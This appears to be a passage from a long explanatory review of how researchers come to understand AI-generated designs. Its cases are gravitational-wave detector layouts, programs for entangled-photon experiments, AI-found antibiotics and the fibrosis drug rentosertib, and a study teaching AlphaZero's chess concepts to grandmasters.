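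At first, the layouts made no sense. Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimised LIGO, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that an early output "was just a mess". The physicists made progress by simplifying the layouts. They made each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible and kept the change if the detector's sensitivity hardly suffered. They also removed unnecessary paths, replaced some groups of mirrors with a single mirror, and tuned what was left. This let them ignore most of the optics, much as symmetry had let mathematicians ignore most of the possible terms in the Jacobian counterexample.

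Krenn and colleagues explain three of the simplified designs in detail. These three and most of the others they examined share an unusual arrangement of the arms. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through a beam splitter. In the new designs, light from two lasers passes through the arms and meets in the corner at a beam splitter with two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light has opposite signs at the two outputs, while the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign at both. A mirror that seals one output therefore makes the laser light cancel and the signals add at the other. This explanation led them to predict that the arrangement would respond to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does. When they swapped Voyager's arms into one of the designs, the response was the same.

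The physicists used a similar experiment to explain a design for detecting supernovae. The design contains a short cavity between two mirrors that weigh only ten grams each, so light pushes on them hard enough to move them. To test whether this movement mattered, the physicists set the mirrors' masses to infinity in the simulation, which kept them still. They found that the movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly. Physicists already knew this effect as an *optical spring*, but had applied it only to LIGO's usual layout.

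Quanta Magazine reports that researchers took months to understand one design, which sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the detector. Adhikari's team concluded that the design probably uses a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. As with the proof about unit distances, experts could explain the design by recognising an existing theory in it.

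These explanations apply to the simplified designs, which are not always as good as the originals. The third simplified design, for signals from merged neutron stars, is only half as sensitive as the layout Urania found. The parts that the physicists removed or changed therefore contributed to the original's sensitivity, and the physicists have not explained how.

Most of the designs in the collection have no detailed explanation. According to *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, many of the tricks are still "completely alien" to the team, which has put 50 designs in a public "zoo" for others to study. New designs may soon arrive faster, since *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) explores replacing the slow simulator with neural networks. Nobody has built one of these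 detectors, so physicists do not know whether any rely on an effect that the simulator gets wrong.

Detectors were probably easier to explain than tiled chips because their parts have separate functions. A physicist who sees a cavity in a simplified layout already knows several functions it might serve, whereas the effect of a single metal tile depends on the tiles around it.

### Searches that return rules

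Krenn's group also designs tabletop experiments with photons. One task was to entangle two photons that had never met, so that they shared a single quantum state. Anton Zeilinger had proposed a way to do this in 1993. The group's program found a simpler one, which Krenn at first assumed was wrong. The physicists then saw that it used an idea from a different area, the interference of several photons, and confirmed mathematically that it should work. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it successfully in 2024.

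Explaining designs one at a time is slow, so the group tried to make the search return a general rule. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that draws a polygon by going forward and then turning 360/N degrees, repeated N times. The program covers every regular polygon, and anyone who reads it can see what the polygons have in common. The researchers wanted similar programs for families of entangled states, with N determining the number of photons.

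Calculating which states a program produces is easy, but finding a program that produces given states is hard. Arlt and colleagues therefore generated 56 million examples by writing random programs and calculating the first three states each one produces. They trained a small language model to predict the program from the three states, then gave it the first three members of 20 families of states that physicists care about.

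For six families, the model wrote a program that also produced the correct larger states. Physicists already knew a rule for four of these but not for the other two, which come from the study of magnetism and of strongly interacting atoms. For another six families, the program matched the three given states but got larger ones wrong. For the remaining eight, the program failed to match even the three given states.

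The successful programs make some kinds of understanding much easier. A reader can see which block of components the loop repeats and lay out a larger experiment, which passes the test of building a variant. This takes no further search, and the computation a search needs grows explosively with the number of photons. But a rule for assembling the experiment does not explain why the unwanted states cancel out, and a physicist still has to work through the interference. A readable program that fits the known cases can also be wrong. The six programs that failed after the third state were as readable as the others and fitted all the data the model had been given. The researchers caught the error by testing larger cases.

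Arlt and colleagues judged the programs' readability themselves and did not test whether other physicists could use them. Their method also works only for families of designs that share a pattern. A chip for one frequency band may not belong to such a family, and engineers would then need another way to make its design understandable.

One option is to restrict the style of the design from the start. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) describes later work that extended the Princeton method to complete amplifiers, where a learned system chooses the circuit and an inverse-design program shapes the metal. *K-TRAIL* cites a 2026 paper from Sengupta's group on amplifiers whose style the designer can set anywhere "from classical to non-intuitive". If engineers used such a program to make an amplifier in each style to the same specification, they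 could measure how much performance they give up for a circuit they can understand. By comparison, simplifying the design of the neutron-star detector halved its sensitivity.

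## Laboratory and clinical evidence on how AI-found drugs come to be explained

Drug researchers have to test a molecule in cells, animals and finally people to learn what it does, because nobody can calculate from known laws how a patient will respond, as physicists can calculate how a detector should behave. Drug researchers have long practice explaining molecules that nobody derived, because they found many drugs by chance or mass screening before they used AI.

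Whether a drug works, how it works in the body, and why the model picked it are three separate questions. A clinical trial can show that patients do better with a drug than without it, but usually not how the drug helps them. Laboratory experiments can uncover a drug's *mechanism of action*, the chain of physical events that produces its effect, even if the drug later fails in patients. Analysing the model can at best identify the features of a molecule that raised its score, and these may have little to do with how the drug works.

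### Halicin and abaucin

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, found that halicin, an experimental diabetes drug, kills bacteria. They had tested 2,335 molecules on the gut bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. The training data included each molecule's arrangement of atoms and bonds, some computed chemical properties, and whether it stopped the bacteria from growing, but nothing about how any of the molecules worked.

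The researchers used the network to score 6,111 existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested the 99 highest-scoring ones that were not in the training data, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. Of the 63 with the lowest scores, only two did. The network only shortlisted halicin, ranking it 89th, and the researchers chose it from the 51 for reasons they could state: it was already in preclinical study, looked unlike the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity.

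Microbiologists often look for an antibiotic's target by exposing bacteria to the drug until some become resistant, then identifying the mutations that protect them. This failed with halicin because no resistant mutants appeared in 30 days. Stokes and colleagues instead measured which genes *E. coli* turns up or down in response to the drug. Genes for swimming became less active, which can happen when a bacterium loses its *proton motive force*, the energy stored across the cell membrane as differences in acidity and voltage.

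Further tests suggested that halicin destroys the difference in acidity. The drug was less potent in more alkaline surroundings. The researchers also used a fluorescent dye that gathers in the membrane in response to voltage and dims as it gathers. Halicin dimmed the dye, as expected if the cells were raising their voltage to make up for the lost difference in acidity. Polymyxin B, an antibiotic that damages the membrane itself, made the dye brighter.

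The most convincing evidence came from combining halicin with other antibiotics. Bacteria use the difference in acidity across their membrane to absorb tetracycline, and mostly use the voltage to absorb kanamycin. If halicin removes the difference in acidity, it should make tetracycline less effective and kanamycin more effective. Both predictions held, but the explanation is still incomplete, because Stokes and colleagues could only suggest how halicin removes the difference, perhaps by binding iron before it reaches the membrane.

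Abaucin, which Stokes's group reported in 2023, was easier to explain because bacteria can become resistant to it. It kills *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a frequent cause of drug-resistant hospital infections. According to *Microbial Technologies Enhanced by Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare Applications*, the researchers trained networks on 480 active and 7,204 inactive molecules, then used them to screen a library of 6,680. Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026) recount how the group found the target in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*. Resistant bacteria had mutations just before a gene in the Lol pathway, which carries lipoproteins (proteins with fatty attachments) from the bacterium's inner membrane to its outer one. Measurements of gene activity also suggested that abaucin disrupts this transport.

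Biologists can explain why blocking the pathway kills the bacterium. The cell can no longer build its outer membrane, and undelivered lipoproteins accumulate in the inner membrane, where some are toxic.

None of these experiments required looking inside a network. Emily Sullivan's view implied this, since she holds that people can learn about the world using a model they cannot read. But Räz and Beisbart's reply also holds, because knowing how halicin kills bacteria does not explain why the network ranked it 89th rather than 2,000th. Four other models the researchers tried ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th, so its high score depended on how the network represented molecules as well as on the training data.

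### Enterololin and a prediction of its target

AI helped to explain the drug enterololin, reported in October 2025, but did not find it. Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University discovered the molecule by testing about 11,000 compounds on a strain of *E. coli* common in people with Crohn's disease and then filtering the active ones by size and structure.

The laboratory then used DiffDock, a generative AI model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* explains that DiffDock starts with guesses about the molecule's position and refines them step by step until it reaches the most likely fit. According to *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025), DiffDock predicted within 100 seconds that enterololin binds to LolCDE, the *E. coli* version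 of the transporter that abaucin disrupts. The most likely position was in LolE, the part of the transporter where the lipoproteins bind.

Denise Catacutan, Stokes and their colleagues tested the prediction in three ways:

1. **Resistant mutants.** They grew *E. coli* that could survive the drug and read its DNA. The mutations were in the genes for LolC or LolE. If the drug acted elsewhere, there would be no obvious reason for protective mutations to appear in these genes.
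2. **Gene expression.** They measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off during treatment. The pattern pointed to trouble with lipoprotein transport. This shows which process the drug disturbs, but a drug could disturb it without touching LolCDE.
3. **Gene silencing.** They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the transporter. Cells that are short of a drug's target usually respond to the drug differently from normal cells, so this connects the disturbed process to a particular protein. The results again supported the prediction.

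Together these tests make a strong case for the prediction, since each could have contradicted it and they have different weaknesses. They also show a good way to use an AI system's explanation. DiffDock gave no argument for its prediction, but the prediction was specific enough for the laboratory to test with standard methods. Stokes told Dillon that the group could not just assume the model was right.

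It is harder to say how much the AI contributed. Stokes says a thorough study of a drug's mechanism can take two years and cost about $2 million, whereas this one took six months and cost $60,000. But no second team studied enterololin without the prediction for comparison. The same laboratory had already used resistant mutants to link abaucin to the Lol pathway, and that method would probably have worked again for enterololin. Gartrell and colleagues describe the project as a search for more molecules that attack this pathway. If that is accurate, the prediction was less surprising than the publicity made it seem.

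One success is also weak evidence about how often such predictions are right. In 2022 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at MIT found that older docking software did no better than chance when they checked its predictions against measurements on twelve *E. coli* proteins. DiffDock uses a newer method, which could be tested fairly by running it on many antibiotics with known targets and counting its mistakes. In MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*, Regina Barzilay, whose laboratory developed DiffDock, says this use of AI is still uncommon.

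The explanation of enterololin has been useful in one respect but problematic in another. The drug is about a thousand times more potent against a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has a leaky outer membrane and cannot pump drugs out than against ordinary *E. coli*. This suggested that ordinary bacteria resist the drug mainly by keeping it out. Researchers therefore combined it with SPR741, which opens the outer membrane, and the drug became as potent against the Crohn's strain as against the leaky one.

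Catacutan and colleagues say that the drug acts narrowly on the family that includes *E. coli*, which would spare most other gut bacteria. But in combination with SPR741 it also had moderate activity against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to another family and has its own version of the LolCDE transporter. Gartrell and colleagues infer that the drug's range depends on how closely a species' transporter resembles that of *E. coli*, rather than on its family. This is a better explanation, but they admit that too little is known about other species' transporters to explain the differences in potency.

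Gartrell and colleagues also discuss two other drugs that block the pathway. The discoverers of lolamicin chose the transporter as a target before they looked for a molecule. Fendiline, an old heart drug, turned up in a screen of existing medicines. A trained network, a laboratory screen, a search that began with a target and a search through old drugs therefore all led to the same pathway. Biologists used similar kinds of experiments to confirm the target each time. How someone found a molecule seems to matter much less for explaining it than whether bacteria can become resistant to it.

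Lolamicin also shows what an explanation can add to a list of results. Its discoverers had added a chemical group called an amine to earlier molecules. More of the modified molecules got into the bacteria, but they no longer blocked the transporter well. A later model of the binding site suggested that this was because the site favours greasy, uncharged groups, and an amine is neither. A chemist who knows this can rule out many other changes before making them.

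### Antibiotics designed from scratch

Halicin, abaucin and enterololin existed before anyone knew they were antibiotics. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), from Collins's laboratory, used generative models to design molecules that nobody had made.

MIT's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes a search for a gonorrhoea drug. The researchers began with F1, a small chemical fragment that their models predicted would be active. Two algorithms then generated about 7 million molecules containing F1, and computational screening reduced these to about 1,000. The researchers asked chemical suppliers to make 80 of them, but the suppliers could make only two. One of these, NG1, killed the bacteria in a dish and treated infected mice.

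Experiments showed that NG1 interacts with LptA, a protein that helps build the outer membrane and that no existing antibiotic targets. The researchers also let the models design molecules to kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, this time with no starting fragment. The best of these, DN1, seems to disrupt the bacterial membrane more broadly rather than acting on a single protein.

Krishnan and colleagues had 24 designs made across both projects, and seven of them killed bacteria selectively. Chemical relatives of NG1 and DN1 were also active, which is some evidence that people can build working variants. Doing so doesn't require knowing the mechanism, since chemists routinely alter a promising molecule and test the results. Chemists should have more to guide their next changes to NG1, which has a known target, than to DN1.

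### An attempt to show the model's reasons

In a 2024 paper, Wong, Collins and colleagues tried to find out why a network picks a molecule. They tested 39,312 compounds against *S. aureus*, trained networks on the results, and used them to score about 12 million more compounds. For each promising compound, they looked for a *rationale*, a part of the molecule that scores highly by itself.

A molecule has too many possible substructures to test each one, so the group used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search removes a few atoms or bonds from the edge of the molecule, uses the network to score what remains, and repeats. It mostly explores the sequences of cuts that have kept the score high so far. The result is a small substructure that scores almost as high as the whole molecule.

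Wong said in MDedge's *How New MRSA Antibiotic Cracked AI's Black Box* that the method can pinpoint which substructure is "causative instead of just correlated" with antibiotic activity. This goes too far, because the search changes the molecule and measures how the score changes, which only shows what causes a high score. Only an experiment can show whether the same substructure kills bacteria, since the network may have learned a correlation. If every active molecule in the training data happened to share a ring of atoms that has no effect on bacteria, the search could single out that ring.

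The group tested 283 compounds and found that activity was more common among those in structural classes suggested by the rationales. The substructures therefore had some power to predict new antibiotics. One class was promising enough to test in mice, where it reduced infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant form of *S. aureus*. But the classes were few and small, so the result is better evidence for that one class than for rationales in general.

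A correct rationale identifies which atoms a chemist should keep, but doesn't explain what they do to the bacterium. The group had to learn this mechanism from laboratory tests, which indicated that the new compounds disrupt the proton motive force, as halicin does. A chemist who wants to make a variant may well find the rationale more useful than the mechanism, while a doctor worried about side effects would want the mechanism.

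### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

Rentosertib has advanced further in human trials than any of these antibiotics, and its developer, Insilico Medicine, proposed a mechanism before it had a molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI first to choose a protein to target and then to design a molecule to block it. The protein, TNIK, relays signals that activate fibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue.

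The choice of TNIK is easier to understand than a network's score for halicin. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the company's platform combined patient data with evidence from published texts, then filtered the candidates for novelty and for how easily a drug could block them. People can inspect and dispute those data and criteria, even if they cannot follow every step of the ranking.

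Chemists can also explain why the molecule fits the protein. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the molecule forms hydrogen bonds with one point on the protein's hinge, and that its greasy part fills a deep pocket nearby. Insilico went from choosing the target to nominating a drug candidate in about 18 months. The first safety trial, reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, involved 78 healthy volunteers.

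The phase IIa results appeared in 2025. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for twelve weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose, 60 mg a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the gain exceeds the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors regard as the smallest change that matters to a patient.

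This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was mainly a check on safety. The 95% confidence intervals for the highest dose (10.9 to 185.9 millilitres) and the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6 millilitres) overlap. Side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

The trial also provides weak evidence about how the drug works. Blood levels of two markers of scarring, COL1A1 and FAP, fell in treated patients, as expected if rentosertib makes fibroblasts less active by blocking TNIK. But these levels should also fall if the drug reduces scarring in some other way.

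Insilico announced a phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported dosing the first patient and called the trial the first of its kind for a drug produced with generative AI. The outcome will provide much more evidence about whether rentosertib works than about its target, TNIK. Biologists have had good evidence for many targets in this disease, yet drugs against them have failed in patients. If rentosertib fails too, its designers may still have been right about how it binds.

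### Drugs that people found and could not explain

Scientists do not fully understand how some approved drugs work, and AI had almost nothing to do with these drugs. It would therefore be unfair to compare AI-found drugs with an ideal in which doctors understand everything they prescribe. Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism of action. These figures are old, and they depend on how much detail is required for a mechanism to count as well defined.

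Lithium is the best-known example. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. He had suspected that a toxin in urine causes mania, and first used lithium only because it made uric acid easier to dissolve for injection into guinea pigs. His theory was wrong, but it led him to a drug that psychiatrists still prescribe. Pharmacologists still disagree about which of lithium's several effects on brain cells matters.

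Regulators do not require companies to explain how a drug works. Since 1962, American law has required them to show that a new drug is safe and to provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that it is effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does require a drug's label to summarise what is known about its mechanism. If the mechanism is unknown, the label must include that fact, as lithium's does. Regulators have even less interest in why a model picked a molecule. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI excludes its use in drug discovery.

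Companies study mechanisms anyway, because it helps them choose doses, anticipate side effects and improve the molecule. Stokes goes further and says that without a detailed understanding, nobody can turn an early antibiotic into a safe and effective treatment. Doctors do use lithium effectively without that understanding, but they have to measure its level in patients' blood regularly because the effective dose is close to a poisonous one.

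### When a missing mechanism does harm

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time the manufacturer withdrew it in 1961, it had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The main failure was that nobody had tested it properly in pregnancy, but knowing the mechanism would have helped in choosing the test. In 2010, researchers in Japan found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. Later work showed that this binding causes cereblon to mark a protein needed for limb development, which the cell then destroys. Mouse cereblon is slightly different, so pregnant mice are poor subjects for this test. A drug can pass a safety test because the test uses the wrong animal, and noticing this takes some knowledge of the mechanism.

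Chemists made a more potent relative of thalidomide, lenalidomide, by trial and error, without understanding how thalidomide worked. American regulators approved lenalidomide in 2005, five years before anyone identified cereblon as thalidomide's target. Once chemists knew about cereblon, they could reuse the mechanism, and they began to design new molecules that make cells destroy other proteins involved in disease.

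Knowing a drug's mechanism does not guarantee its safety either. After John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, chemists used this knowledge to design painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, reached millions of patients before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The explanation of how the drug worked was correct, but it did not cover all of the drug's effects on the body.

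An explanation can also be wrong for years without anyone noticing. In 2019 Ann Lin, Jason Sheltzer and colleagues used CRISPR to remove the supposed targets of several experimental cancer drugs from cancer cells. The cells grew normally without these proteins, and the drugs still killed them, so the drugs must have been working in some other way. Some had already reached clinical trials. The group found that one of the drugs actually targets a protein called CDK11. Researchers could test rentosertib the same way, by removing TNIK from lung fibroblasts and checking whether the drug still has an effect.

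## A teaching experiment with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

Biologists worked out how AI-found drugs kill bacteria by studying the molecules, without looking inside the networks that picked them. A chess network produces no molecule to study, and nobody can directly read the matrices inside it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by extracting ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that human players seem not to use, and testing whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

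AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and how the game will end. A search uses these estimates to compare possible lines of play and choose a move.

### Familiar concepts inside the network

Three years earlier, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had asked in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) whether the network contains ideas that chess players already have. They wrote each concept as a formula that a computer can evaluate for any position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. They then trained a *linear probe* to estimate the concept's value as a weighted sum of the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce for that position. If the estimates are accurate on new positions, the activations contain the concept in a form that a weighted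 sum can recover.

Many of the probes succeeded, although AlphaZero had trained on no human games. Their accuracy typically began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the fitted piece values were roughly those that beginners learn.

The network's later layers were harder to interpret, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found there. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) had similar difficulty with a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

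A network can also contain a concept without using it. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites a study of a program for the board game Hex. The program encoded which places on the board no longer mattered but still played there. Schut and colleagues therefore searched the later layers for concepts related to choosing moves.

### The search for unfamiliar concepts

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves. Any idea behind such a difference probably arose late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

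In each position, AlphaZero's search produces one preferred line of play and several rejected ones. If a plan lies behind the preferred line, some quantity inside the network should be higher along that line than along the others. To find it, Schut and colleagues solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5.

Here v is the concept vector, a list with one number for each unit in a chosen layer of the network, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. T is the length of the preferred line, counting each player's move separately. The list zₜ⁺ holds the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ,ⱼ⁻ holds the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step j. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

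Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on a rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) meets the condition because it gives 5 for the preferred line and 3 for the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives 1 and 4. Minimising ‖v‖₁ tends to set most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few units. The problem is *convex*, so a computer cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

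Finding such a vector is little evidence that it represents a real concept. The two layers they searched have 16,384 units each, and a single position presumably supplies far fewer comparisons than that, so some direction will nearly always separate the lines. Evidence that the concept is real has to come from how the vector behaves in other positions.

Schut and colleagues therefore collected other positions in which the same vector separated preferred lines from rejected ones. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

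Last, the researchers filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

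An idea that passes this filter may still occur in human games. AlphaZero's directions only had to fit better than the human ones, and they may have had an advantage because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It would help to know how often the filter rejects well-known concepts extracted in the same way.

### What the grandmasters did

A chess blogger's post on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the 2022 paper on AlphaZero's knowledge, so at least one player already knew the program's play well. The published scores are anonymous.

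Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all, and nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

The researchers did not explain the concepts in words either. They wanted to avoid errors that a written description might introduce, and chess players are used to learning a theme from a set of puzzles.

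| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A solution had to match AlphaZero's. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "something new". They also found the positions very complicated, and one called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. The players admired particular moves, but their comments don't show that they saw what the moves had in common.

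### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to develop a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the same diagonal to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so the only difference from the position after the grandmaster's move is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7.

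The difference matters four moves later. In the continuation AlphaZero calculated, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight out of a bishop's way so that the bishop attacks the queen. White gives up the queen for the knight and then the bishop. White is better despite trading nine points for six by the usual count, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. White would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

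Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess. According to Schut and colleagues, the new element is their combination, in which White gives up the queen for a lasting advantage rather than an immediate attack.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different: White makes a quiet queen move that later allows a pawn to advance in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, but that description could fit a lot of good chess. They concede that it may not be clear what the two positions share. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

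*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether players miss such moves because they lack a concept. A grandmaster may know that a pawn on h6 can be a weakness but fail to see that the queen sacrifice works several moves later. In that case AlphaZero would be better at calculation, and there would be no new idea to teach. This plausibly explains the low scores at the start. It explains the improvement less easily, because studying a dozen solutions doesn't make anyone much better at calculation, though the players may have learned which lines were worth calculating.

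### Whether the players learned the concepts

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the results don't justify a stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores improved on eight concepts and fell on two, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but much less clearly so. It also depends heavily on one player, who accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. The other three players went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

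A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group. Each player's first score served as the baseline, so any improvement could have come from learning a concept or from getting used to the task. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might expect the answer to be a quiet or unnatural-looking move. With three candidate moves, rejecting the most natural one would then raise the player's chance of guessing right from a third to a half.

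Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think elite players are less prone to it because they already look for hidden ideas routinely. Their experiment with the artificial student is a reason for caution, because training on the positions for one concept also improved the student's choices in random positions from AlphaZero's games. That comparison was informative because the student improved more on the concept itself, but the experiment with the grandmasters included no such comparison.

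A controlled experiment would not be difficult to run. Half the players could study AlphaZero's solutions for the concept tested at the end, while the other half study equally surprising solutions for different concepts. If both groups improved equally, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not about the concept. The puzzles from the original study are public, but AlphaZero's code and the players' individual answers are not. No replication with other grandmasters seems to have appeared by late 2026.

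Even an improvement measured against a control group could come from matching patterns. The final puzzles were new, so players could not have solved them by memorising moves. This is some evidence that players could reuse what they had learned, though only on problems that resemble the examples. The study did not ask players to predict how moving a pawn would affect the plan, or to construct a position where the same plan works. Those tasks would better show whether a player knew which features of the position mattered.

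*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, which is to ask the player whether the machine's concept is present in a new position. A player who had learned only to prefer strange moves should do badly on this test. The paper also proposes having a model quiz the learner to find gaps in understanding, whereas the grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves.

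The players could pass such tests without being able to name the concept, like Grimm's mechanic, who can repair an engine but can't say how. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, and cites the grandmaster study as evidence that such concepts can be "alien, but learnable". The study tentatively supports the claim that they are learnable. The claim that they are alien depends on the novelty filter, and the idea behind the bishop move is at least partly familiar.

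### A larger experiment with a simpler idea

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) included the control group that the chess study lacked. The researchers asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of linked points, where each link added or subtracted points from their score. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely find this strategy because they tend to avoid early losses, but a learning program found it within a few minutes of training.

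The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. From the second generation on, each player chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only the candidates' scores. They watched that player's moves and reproduced them, then tried to solve the networks themselves. Every network was different, so copying a sequence of moves would not help with the next one.

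Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and in nine of them it lasted through every later generation. In each later generation, about 30–50% of the players in these 15 populations described the strategy in writing, though nobody had explained it to them.

This is much better evidence that people can learn a machine's discovery from examples. But this discovery fits in one sentence, and at least one person found it unaided. AlphaZero's concepts are much harder to state, and the chess study doesn't show whether the players could pass them on to others.

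### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Nobody had described AlphaZero's concepts well in words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested whether a language model could explain the moves of another chess engine, Stockfish. The model received four positions that followed Stockfish's best move and four that followed a weaker one. It had to name features that distinguished the two groups and write each feature as a short program, so that a computer could check it on 24 new positions.

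A third of the new positions were near misses, in which the player began with the best move but later lost the advantage. These exposed superficial explanations. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original groups perfectly but was also true of the near misses, so it could not explain why one side was better.

Each feature's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. When asked directly for explanations, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of general features from 200,000 positions, keeping those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. They chose explanations from that collection. Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested. The method also raised every model's score in Go, and it worked in draughts and shogi.

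These scores are still very low. Labelling each position by coin toss would average about 35%, because the worst result in three groups of eight would usually be about three correct. Real features do worse partly because they tend to be true of nearly all the similar positions in a group or nearly none. The features still contain some information about good play, since sets of features with higher scores agreed with Stockfish's preferences more often.

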